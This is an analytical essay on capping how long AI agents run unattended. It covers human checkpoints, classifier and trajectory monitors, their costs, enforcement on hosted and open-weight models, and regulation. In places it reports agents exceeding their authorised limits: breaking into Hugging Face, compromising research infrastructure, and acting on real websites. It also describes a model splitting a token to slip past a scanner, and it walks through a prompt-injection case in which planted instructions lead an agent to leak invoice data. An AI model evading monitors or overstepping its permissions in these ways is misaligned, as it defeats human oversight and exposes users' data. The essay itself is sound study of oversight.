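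Schulman called this a leash, though he admitted the name doesn't quite fit because the model itself would enforce the rule. He thought developers could start on it with current methods and that it would already help against scams that trick an assistant into spending money or giving away passwords. He also expected strong pressure to remove the leash because it would slow everything down. He worried most that regulators would use the rule to protect jobs, and pointed to New York's subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them.

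Some evidence suggests that people approve fewer unsafe requests when they understand them better. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw only an ordinary prompt answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly and approved 55% of unsafe requests. When the history and likely result were clearly laid out, those figures were 82% and 24%. Most of that gain came from seeing more information. Compared with a plain log of the same facts, the clearer layout cut unsafe approvals by about eight percentage points, with an uncertainty range that included no effect.

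A quiz can show only that the approver has followed the AI system's explanation, which may be false. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, the approver will learn the same mistake from it and still pass. To catch such errors, somebody other than the agent would have to supply the facts.

The other obstacle is the time approvals take. If each took ten minutes, one person could handle six an hour, or 0.06% of the actions 20 busy agents take. Covering the full 0.8% would require more than 13 people. Schulman's rule therefore suits a small number of large decisions, and most irreversible actions would need a lighter check.

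### Judging a whole sequence

A reviewer may fully understand an agent's next action and still miss that it completes a harmful series of actions. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A note from a vendor contains planted instructions, which the agent follows, copying the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved the auditor and allowed the agent to send email, and the file name is unremarkable.

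Trajectory-level monitoring, which can trigger a checkpoint based on a pattern across many actions, is meant for cases like this. OpenAI adopted it after its long-running model got past a security scanner by splitting a password-like token in two and rejoining the pieces later. The monitor checks the agent's actions as they accumulate for signs that the agent is working around a restriction. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

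Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where files come from. It records what the agent does and ignores what the agent says about it. When the agent reads three files and writes a fourth, the fourth inherits the history of all three. Before the agent sends anything out, the monitor compares that history with the user's instructions and labels the transfer allowed, a violation, or, if the records are incomplete, unknown. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked both violations and unknowns, the share of unsafe requests that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

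File histories alone can't always show whether a request is unsafe, because a file of totals also comes from the raw invoice rows. The monitor has to track what the agent did to those rows. Participants also missed some violations that depended on links between several steps, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the monitor's summary or a plain log.

A monitor also has to link related sessions, just as a cap that counts chained work does. Otherwise, if one agent builds the file on Monday and another sends it on Tuesday, the monitor will treat them as two harmless jobs.

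### When the reviewer is another model

People can't read every step of 20 long runs, so models increasingly do the reviewing. Claude Code used to ask for approval of each action by default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead, the default for new sessions on several plans. It has since made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

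In the experiment with the paid testers, the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so having a person review what the classifier allowed would have added very little. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't use them to get a command approved.

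A user knows things about the job that they never wrote down. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the models that review agents' actions in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on jobs such as clearing out old files. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have allowed, and stronger models didn't reliably do better. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files. A stranger would have missed many of these too, but the user might have recognised a colleague's files at once.

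When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the limits to each request, the reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of those 132 actions. The agents also behaved better, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. Taking a minute to write down the limits before a run may help more with this kind of mistake than spending hours approving commands during it.

Independence is another loss. Qwen Code's agent and reviewer ran on the same model in these tests, so a misunderstanding that led the agent astray could also lead the reviewer to approve the result. An agent can also try again after a refusal. Claude Code tells it to look for a safer approach, and usually it finds one. But if an agent kept attempting the same forbidden thing and the classifier missed 17% of attempts independently, the chance of getting through within three tries would be

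1 − 0.83<sup>3</sup> ≈ 43%.

Nobody can hold a classifier responsible for a bad approval, which matters where the law requires human oversight. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Replacing people with classifiers also makes runs longer, because a classifier's approval isn't human input. With manual approval, Claude Code had to wait for a person every few commands. In auto mode it can work for hours, and it returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. An agent that the classifier never blocks may never reach a human checkpoint unless its user has written a rule requiring one.

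## Commercial demand for long runs

Companies that sell AI agents advertise how long the agents can work unattended, and an autonomy cap would take that selling point away. Customers want to hand over a job in the evening and collect it in the morning. A cap that prevented this would delay work, take up reviewers' time or reduce sales.

### What vendors have claimed

In September 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. The Verge reported that one such run had built a chat application of about 11,000 lines. That November, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests. Both figures are elapsed times on tasks the companies chose themselves. OpenAI promoted its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, for better "long-horizon work" and built-in compaction, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex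 is its most advanced agentic coding model yet*. Compaction makes longer runs possible but can drop safety rules during the run.

The claims grew with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon, which offers Fable 5 to its cloud customers, said the model could work "for days at a time" in a harness like Claude Code. *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026) repeats a statement by the payments company Stripe that the model took a day to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines. Stripe estimated that the same work would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

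The most detailed account of an overnight run is in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). Silas Alberti, head of research at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked Fable 5 at bedtime to keep going until morning. It worked for eight hours without help and, in Alberti's judgement the next day, made real progress. Alberti describes no other check. Earlier models had stayed on task for a few minutes, or perhaps an hour. Fable 5 still failed most of the hardest problems on Cognition's own coding benchmark, scoring about 30%, compared with about 10% for the previous Opus model.

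Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* claims that Fable 5.2, the current model, can do loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents". If 1,000 subagents each worked for 24 hours, they would put in 3,000 eight-hour days, or about 12 working years. Anthropic bases the claim on its own testing and gives no run times or error rates with it.

OpenAI, by contrast, promises in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra will produce better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which would tend to make runs shorter. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained of unproductive loops and of tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

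Google gives fewer run times in hours. It calls Gemini 4 Carbon its strongest model for "long-horizon agentic workflows", in a description copied by Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*. In *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), Google described the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash by how long the work takes people, promising help with tasks that used to take a developer days or an auditor weeks. Google Cloud tells business customers that they need agents "capable of running for hours or days", and that each agent should have its own identity so that customers can trace and monitor it.

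### Why running for 30 hours is not a measure of ability

In 2026, Anthropic's models twice wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first attempt, in which Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had done it in 30 hours. The first run was longer by a factor of

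11 × 24 ÷ 30 = 8.8,

so if run length measured ability, the older model would be almost nine times as able. The newer model's 30 hours also matches the figure Anthropic gave for Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier, when one of the results was a chat application.

The number of agents matters too. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents took part in the first attempt. Even 24 agents running continuously for 11 days would have put in more than 6,300 agent-hours. The second attempt may have been faster partly because it used more agents, or because Anthropic had learned from the first.

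The Fermat result is convincing because Lean checks each step of the proof, however long the agents took to write it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on a proof in Lean by a different route, congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Most office work has no equivalent of Lean, so a vendor can more easily report how long an agent ran than how much of its work was right.

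Ordinary computer tasks show the same pattern. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A long run is not necessarily a sign of skill, because the model may be slow, repeat itself or wait for something else to finish.

### How much people use long runs

The fullest published figures on demand come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports on the company's own research staff. In mid-August 2026, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. In late March the median had been $14, according to the investor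 Tomasz Tunguz.

In Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, the 3.1 figure becomes three days of research output for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* is more accurate: the figure means 24.8 hours of agent running time, added up over every agent and subagent, and running time isn't output. Tunguz suggests that it could amount to one AI working around the clock. But Tunguz also reports that the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, and

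24.8 ÷ 4 = 6.2 hours each,

which fits inside an ordinary working day. A cap that stopped agents when people went home would have little effect on the second pattern and would ruin the first. The total can't show which is more common.

OpenAI's figures on human help are more useful for judging caps. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents may have finished many of these tasks much faster, although Kahn describes the four to eight hours as the time the agents took. A checkpoint would have been less disruptive in these tasks because someone was already paying attention. However, people chose when to step in, and a timer might have stopped the agent at a less useful moment. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

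Demand has spread beyond researchers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that, among OpenAI's employees, median use of the company's agent rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. These employees have unusual access to OpenAI's products, and among the public most runs of Claude Code still last under a minute. Evidence from other firms consists mainly of success stories selected by vendors such as Cognition.

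Falling prices especially encourage long runs, because an agent rereads its history at every step and providers charge less for text they have already processed. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut its price for ordinary input by 20% but its price for stored input by 60%, from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens. For an agent that reread 200,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps, or 200 million tokens in total, the bill for rereading would fall from $200 to $80.

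Some agents, such as Devin, can watch a company's chat channel and start work on a problem without being asked. Alberti expects 90% of agent sessions to start this way within a year or two. These sessions don't begin with a human instruction, so a cap would have to count time from the agent's first action or require approval before the session starts.

### What an interruption costs

With a one-hour cap, the ten-hour billing job stops at 7 p.m. and waits 14 hours for its first review, until the programmer arrives at 9 a.m. Without a cap, the job would be finished by then.

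Even if the programmer then starts each review immediately and finishes it in ten minutes, the job doesn't finish that day. The programmer and the agent alternate until 6 p.m., when the programmer goes home. The agent completes its ninth hour of work at 6.20 p.m. and waits again. The job ends at 10.10 the following morning, more than 25 hours after the programmer would have had it without the cap. The nine reviews accounted for only 90 minutes of that delay, and waiting overnight accounted for most of the rest. A three-hour job started at 9 a.m. with the same cap would need two reviews and finish only 20 minutes late.

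A company that wants to decide whether a stop is worth its cost can compare

q × L with r + d × w,

where q is the chance that the review prevents a loss, L is the size of that loss, r is the cost of the review, d is the cost of each hour's delay and w is the number of hours the agent waits. With invented but modest figures, let the programmer's time cost $100 an hour, so that a review costs about $17, and let each hour of delay cost $20. If one review in 20 prevents a loss, a daytime stop with a 15-minute wait pays for itself when the loss is above

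(17 + 5) ÷ 0.05 = $440.

For the stop at 7 p.m., the loss has to be above

(17 + 280) ÷ 0.05 = $5,940.

At night, the potential loss must be more than 13 times as large as during the day to justify a stop, because no reviewer is there to answer.

Human review costs more than running the agent. Latent.Space (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, put the model's price at under $6 an hour after extensive testing, so a ten-hour run would cost less than $60, while nine reviews would cost $150. As agents get cheaper, human attention makes up a larger share of the total cost, and a manager looking for savings will look there first.

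A company can avoid the long wait by paying someone to review at night. If each review takes ten minutes, one person can cover six jobs that stop hourly. Ten hours of that person's time costs $1,000, or about $167 per job, compared with about $500 for a 25-hour delay. This makes hourly caps affordable for a company with plenty of overnight work, though not for a lone programmer. But the night reviewer would be unfamiliar with each job, and unfamiliar reviewers often miss limits that the user never wrote down.

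Moving the stop would be cheaper still. The agent could work all night on a copy of the database and ask for approval only before switching the company over to it. It would finish at 4 a.m. and wait five hours, which would cost almost nothing because nobody would have used the result before 9 a.m. Commercial pressure therefore favours triggered checkpoints over timed ones. That is a reasonable trade-off for the billing job, provided that the agent can't reach anything outside its copy. A triggered checkpoint would give much less protection against an agent that used the ten hours before it to look for a way out.

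Businesses have had a commercial reason to check on agents early in a run. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, in an edition about the Japanese internet company Rakuten, describes how one wrong assumption at the start could waste a five-hour or day-long job unless a person checked in and caught it. Rakuten's Yusuke Kaji says that Fable 5 checks its own work as it goes. If that holds up, companies will have much less commercial reason to check early, because the model will catch the mistakes that used to waste their money. The public will still have a reason to want early checks, because a model that checks its work against the wrong goal, or hides what it is doing, won't report the problem.

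### Pressure to remove caps

Vendors have little to gain from a cap. Many charge by use, and OpenAI's *The work now within reach* says this lets customers "spend more as they find more value". Customers care about finished work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that buyers want to know "the price per task". By that measure, the ten-hour job costs $60 without reviews and $210 with nine of them, not counting any delay. A company that kept the reviews while its competitors dropped them would have to show customers that the reviews were worth the extra $150.

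Product design already reflects the demand for long runs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* treats a turn that ends before the work is done as a problem and directs developers to a section called "Finish the whole task". The guide also covers approvals, so customers who want stops can still have them. A cap that customers can switch off is likely to survive mainly at companies where someone has a reason to defend it.

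Vendors can also argue that better behaviour makes caps unnecessary. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident that gives a model a very difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in public products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said that more autonomous models have to be more trustworthy, and that the company had taken care to keep Astra within its users' intentions, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Yet OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, so its lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't clearly justify longer runs.

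### Reasons a cap might last

Liability could give a company a reason to stop a run for review. Suppose a fault in the billing job would cost the company $1,000 and its customers $9,000. If one review in 20 prevents such a loss, the stop at 7 p.m. is worth $50 to the company and costs $297, so the company skips it. If the company had to compensate its customers, the stop would be worth $500 and the company would keep it, even if the law didn't mention run length. But the company could instead prevent the loss with a backup, which costs less than a night's delay. Liability is also limited for catastrophes, since no court can make a company pay for one that destroys it.

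Insurers could make the requirement explicit by refusing to cover unattended runs longer than, say, four hours, or by charging more for them. A customer who wanted an overnight run would then see its price in advance. To set that price, an insurer needs to know how losses vary with run length, and it can't learn this from lists of accidents such as Cyera's.

AI companies have also accepted serious disruption to their own work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and announced this in August. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused again, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited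 internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, as it described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

These decisions show that a company will give up valuable time when it is alarmed enough, but they are weaker evidence that it would keep a cap. Each followed an incident, and OpenAI's two pauses ended within about two weeks. A company with a cap loses working time every night, even after people have forgotten the reason for it. The companies also restricted their own research, whereas a cap on customers' agents could send those customers to a competitor.

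Even inside OpenAI, the work moved elsewhere. On 7 August, early evidence of Astra's hacking ability led the company to require more secure conditions for running the model. Over the following week, the computing it assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. If A is the original Astra-class share and B is the rest, then

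0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A,

and total computing fell by only about 2%. OpenAI considers the pattern consistent with researchers switching to models without the new restrictions. A cap on one model could have the same result. If Astra had to stop every hour and a slightly weaker model could run all night, many users would choose the weaker one for overnight jobs, which might be either safer or more dangerous.

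Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards. Pachocki also sees a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, because people need them to build defences. A company could use that argument to excuse itself from almost any limit.

An agreement among competitors would ease the pressure on each. On 30 November 2026, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reports that they suggested measuring the gap by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities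 for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan and OpenAI's leaders were discussing limits on capability, which would apply however long a model ran, as would the ban that Cohen and colleagues proposed. A joint cap on run length would likewise keep companies from losing customers by going first, but it would be harder to verify. A laboratory can measure a model's perplexity before release, while a run-length cap has to hold every time a customer starts an agent, including on computers that the laboratory doesn't control.

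## Enforcing a cap on hosted and self-hosted agents

Suppose the programmer with the overnight billing job wants to remove a one-hour cap. How hard that is depends on where the cap is enforced and who controls the computers that run the model.

### Places to put a cap

A developer can train a model to stop after a certain amount of work and ask for a person. The training applies wherever the model runs, but it only makes stopping more likely. A programmer could defeat it without changing the model, by writing a script that answers "continue" every time. A limit in the harness forces the agent to stop, though whoever runs the harness can usually change the limit. An employer could lock the settings, but the programmer might then write a new harness, since the basic loop takes only a few lines of code.

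A limit on the provider's servers is much firmer, because a hosted model can't produce any more output without them, and only the provider can remove the limit. A cloud company that rents out computers could also shut a machine down after a set time. But it can normally see only how busy the machine is, not what it is doing, so it may not be able to tell a long-running agent from a website. Customers could also avoid the cloud company's limit by renting from someone else or buying their own hardware.

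The law can require one of these parties to halt a program, though it can't halt the program itself. Only lawmakers can repeal that requirement, but the responsible party can still ignore it if nobody checks for compliance.

Even if strictly enforced, a company's cap on its customers' agents doesn't limit the agents the company runs itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so such a cap would not have stopped them.

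### Joining requests into runs

Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions, but it says it has "no reliable way" to group requests from customers' own agents into sessions. If it enforced a cap on its servers, it therefore couldn't tell the hundredth step of one run from the first step of another.

An agent normally resends the conversation so far at each step, so a provider could guess that two requests belong to the same run if one begins with the whole text of the other. This match fails when the harness replaces the history with a summary, or when a subagent starts with a fresh conversation. Someone who wanted to hide a long run could also break the match by rewording the first line.

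The provider also can't reliably tell whether a human is overseeing an agent. Anthropic points out that an agent may look fully autonomous in the company's data while a person reviews its results elsewhere. A provider could also easily mistake an agent's message for a person's. In the overnight research experiment, for example, a manager agent restarted the others with a fixed message. A provider that reset the count after each human message would need some proof that a human sent it, such as a tap on a security key.

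Anthropic cites work by Chan and colleagues (2024) on agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents more visible. To enforce a cap with these tools, the harness might get an identifier from the provider when a job starts, attach it to every request and pass it on to every subagent. The provider would count the actions under that identifier and, after the hundredth action, refuse further requests until a person approves the work. The log would record who approved it and when.

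This works for customers who cooperate. One who doesn't could ask for a new identifier every hour, so the provider would also need a limit on the whole account. But an account limit only caps total hours, not how long agents run without review. If a company's 1,000 programmers each run an agent for half an hour a day and review the results, the account uses 500 agent-hours. One programmer who leaves 20 subagents running unreviewed for ten hours adds 200. A daily limit of 1,000 agent-hours, which leaves some room for busy days, would allow both. A customer could also split a job between two providers, and neither would see the whole job unless they shared their records.

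How much this reduces privacy depends on what the log contains. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, describes tools that Anthropic released in August for retrieving full transcripts of Claude Code sessions on programmers' own machines. A transcript of the billing job could include customers' payment records, the company's private code and every question the programmer asked. Hyrax says the logs still can't confirm that anyone had properly given the agent the access it used. Some customers want no record kept at all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists zero data retention, a promise to keep none of a customer's text, among the advantages of closed models.

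To enforce a simple cap, a provider could store the number of actions, the start time and the time of the last approval, without keeping any of the customer's text. Those records would still reveal when each employee works. The provider also couldn't use them to connect chained sessions that share only a file, unless the customer declared the connection or the provider looked at the contents. So a provider can cap honest customers with little loss of privacy, but catching dishonest ones would require reading a lot of customers' work.

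### When the user has the weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can monitor use and ban users only while they control access to the model. Once they publish the weights, they lose that control permanently. People with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and a trained habit of stopping for approval would probably be no harder to undo. The limit in the harness may be a single number in a settings file, which they could also change.

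Many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them instead of using their own computers, and that company could impose a cap. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, had open weights in August 2026. But several hosts may sell the same model, so a customer who reached a cap at one could switch to another the same day. A law requiring every host in a country to impose a cap would be harder to avoid.

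Running a model privately also means using a less capable one. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on a general capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on how long ago a closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the strongest models in existence.

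Most other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average of four months for early 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared the hacking ability of the open-weight GLM-5.3 with that of earlier closed models and found a lag of six to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4, another leading open model, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

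The estimated lag of open models depends a good deal on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests they can see. AISI found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks, though it had fewer of the long ones. For long unattended work, six months therefore seems a better guess than Raschka's three.

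The lag can be converted into a difference in task horizon. If the best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that is m months behind has a horizon of

2<sup>−m/3.6</sup>

times the best. At three months that is 56%. At six months it is 31%, or about one third, and at twelve months it is 10%. So if the best hosted model had a horizon of 30 hours, an open-weight model six months behind would have one of about nine and a half hours, and a model a year behind would have one of three hours. The twelve-month case is roughly what a hobbyist might run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best within a year or less.

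These ratios depend heavily on the doubling time. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data but converted it to a ratio of only 1.74, because it found that closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. Mozilla also found that open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch AI's averages show little sign of that, since the lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

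### Long runs by open-weight models

Open-weight models can already keep working for a long time. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro up to 100 million tokens per run to attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, before stalling. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

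Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reports. A person with a private copy can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%.

One success in ten is weak evidence, though, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The evaluators also gave the model its initial access to the network, which was deliberately vulnerable and had nobody defending it. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the latest closed models on exploit development and other tests.

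Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that, over extended sessions, Kimi K3 kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2, which may explain why it got further than its predecessors. Those abilities are just as useful in ordinary work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic had made its fortune from. A company that wants to run agents overnight without a cap can now do so with models it controls.

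### What the law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is the EU's main rule on supervising AI systems. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Those people must be able to monitor the system, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy.

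Article 14 sets no maximum time or number of actions, but it does contain one fixed checkpoint. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. A match triggers the checkpoint however long the system has been running.

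These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. High-risk systems built into regulated products have a later deadline, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the main stages of implementation complete by 2 August 2028.

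The billing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it. An agent that sorted job applications overnight would be a harder case. Its developer could argue that a stop button and a clear log are enough. A regulator could reply that nobody is effectively overseeing the agent while everyone is asleep. If courts agreed with the regulator, Article 14 would limit unattended runs even though it doesn't mention their length. A company could also comply by paying somebody to watch the agent overnight.

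Singapore's guidance deals with agents more directly. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework that advises organisations on using agents responsibly. According to FutureCIO, its recommendations include limiting agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and defining significant checkpoints that require human approval. An autonomy cap would be one way to follow this advice, but the framework is voluntary.

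Osogami's limit on consecutive actions is a research proposal, not a bill. The open-source projects' bans on unsupervised agents are in force, but they apply only to contributions to those projects, and the maintainers can't see how anyone runs an agent elsewhere.

American oversight has a gap around open models, where caps are weakest. A voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Extending legal duties to self-hosted agents would still help, because most companies obey the law and have records that an inspector can demand, but it would do little about a criminal with a private server.

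### Capping only the strongest hosted models

Supporters of caps can accept all this and still argue that capping the strongest hosted models would cover much of the danger, because those models can carry out the longest plans and only a few companies run them. If an open-weight model has a third of their task horizon, leaving it uncapped matters less.

That argument is good if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else. For example, an agent might have to outwit defenders who use the best available models, which would put a weaker open model at a disadvantage however long it ran. But many targets don't improve as fast as the models do. If an attack on a hospital's old computers needs a task horizon of 30 hours today, it will still need 30 hours next year. Once the best hosted models reach that level, an open-weight model with no cap will reach it about six months later. GLM 5.3 has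 already broken into Firefox in tests, so for some dangers that delay has already passed.

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The Next Web reports a disagreement about how well defenders can use that time. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that defences built with open models can protect against millions of attacks, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July breach. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

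A strict cap could also make the weaker model more attractive. A hosted agent with a one-hour cap would stop after doing about 8.5 hours' worth of human work. In the earlier example, an uncapped open-weight model could finish jobs that take a person 9.5 hours about half the time. The hosted model would be more reliable on jobs it can finish within an hour, but a programmer who mainly wants to avoid interruptions until morning might choose the open-weight one.

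The case for a cap is strongest for accidents and for agents that pursue aims nobody gave them. Most people who run agents don't want either, so they have some reason to keep a cap even where they could delete it, and the strongest models are probably the most dangerous if they go wrong. To guard against these failures, the cap has to cover the laboratories' own research, where the newest models run first. A cap offers much less protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker who needs a long unattended run can download a model and run it without one.

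## Limits of time and place on autonomous weapons

Weapons lawyers were calling for limits on unattended machines years before people began running coding agents unattended. Some drones and missiles can search an area and attack whatever matches a stored description, such as the signal of an enemy radar. The commander who launches one has to judge the attack without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit or when, which is possible only if the weapon stays within limits the commander knows.

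### Judging an attack in advance

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must call off an attack if they learn that they misjudged the target or the likely harm.

Suppose a commander sends out a drone at noon to destroy radars, and the only radar nearby stands in an empty field. By 8 p.m., its crew has moved it next to a hospital. The commander's judgement was sound at noon, but it doesn't cover an attack on the radar in its new position.

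Area matters too, and without a separate limit it grows quickly with time. A drone that flies at 100 km an hour for t hours can reach any target within an area of

π × (100t)<sup>2</sup> square kilometres.

The area is about 7,900 square kilometres after half an hour and 126,000 after two hours, so staying in the air four times as long gives the commander 16 times as much ground to know about.

Even in a small fixed area, conditions can change while a drone waits. Suppose 12 civilian vehicles enter each hour, and the drone has a one in 1,000 chance of mistaking each for a target. The chance of at least one mistake is about 0.6% over half an hour, when six vehicles enter, and about 11% over ten hours, when 120 do.

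Limits on time and place reduce an autonomous weapon's opportunities to make mistakes, but they don't make it better at recognising targets. *CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.7* (2019), a working paper for UN talks on these weapons, accepts that restricting a weapon's task, time and area can offset some of the unpredictability caused by its surroundings. But machine learning adds further unpredictability, and the paper treats human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off as minimum requirements.

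### The Red Cross position

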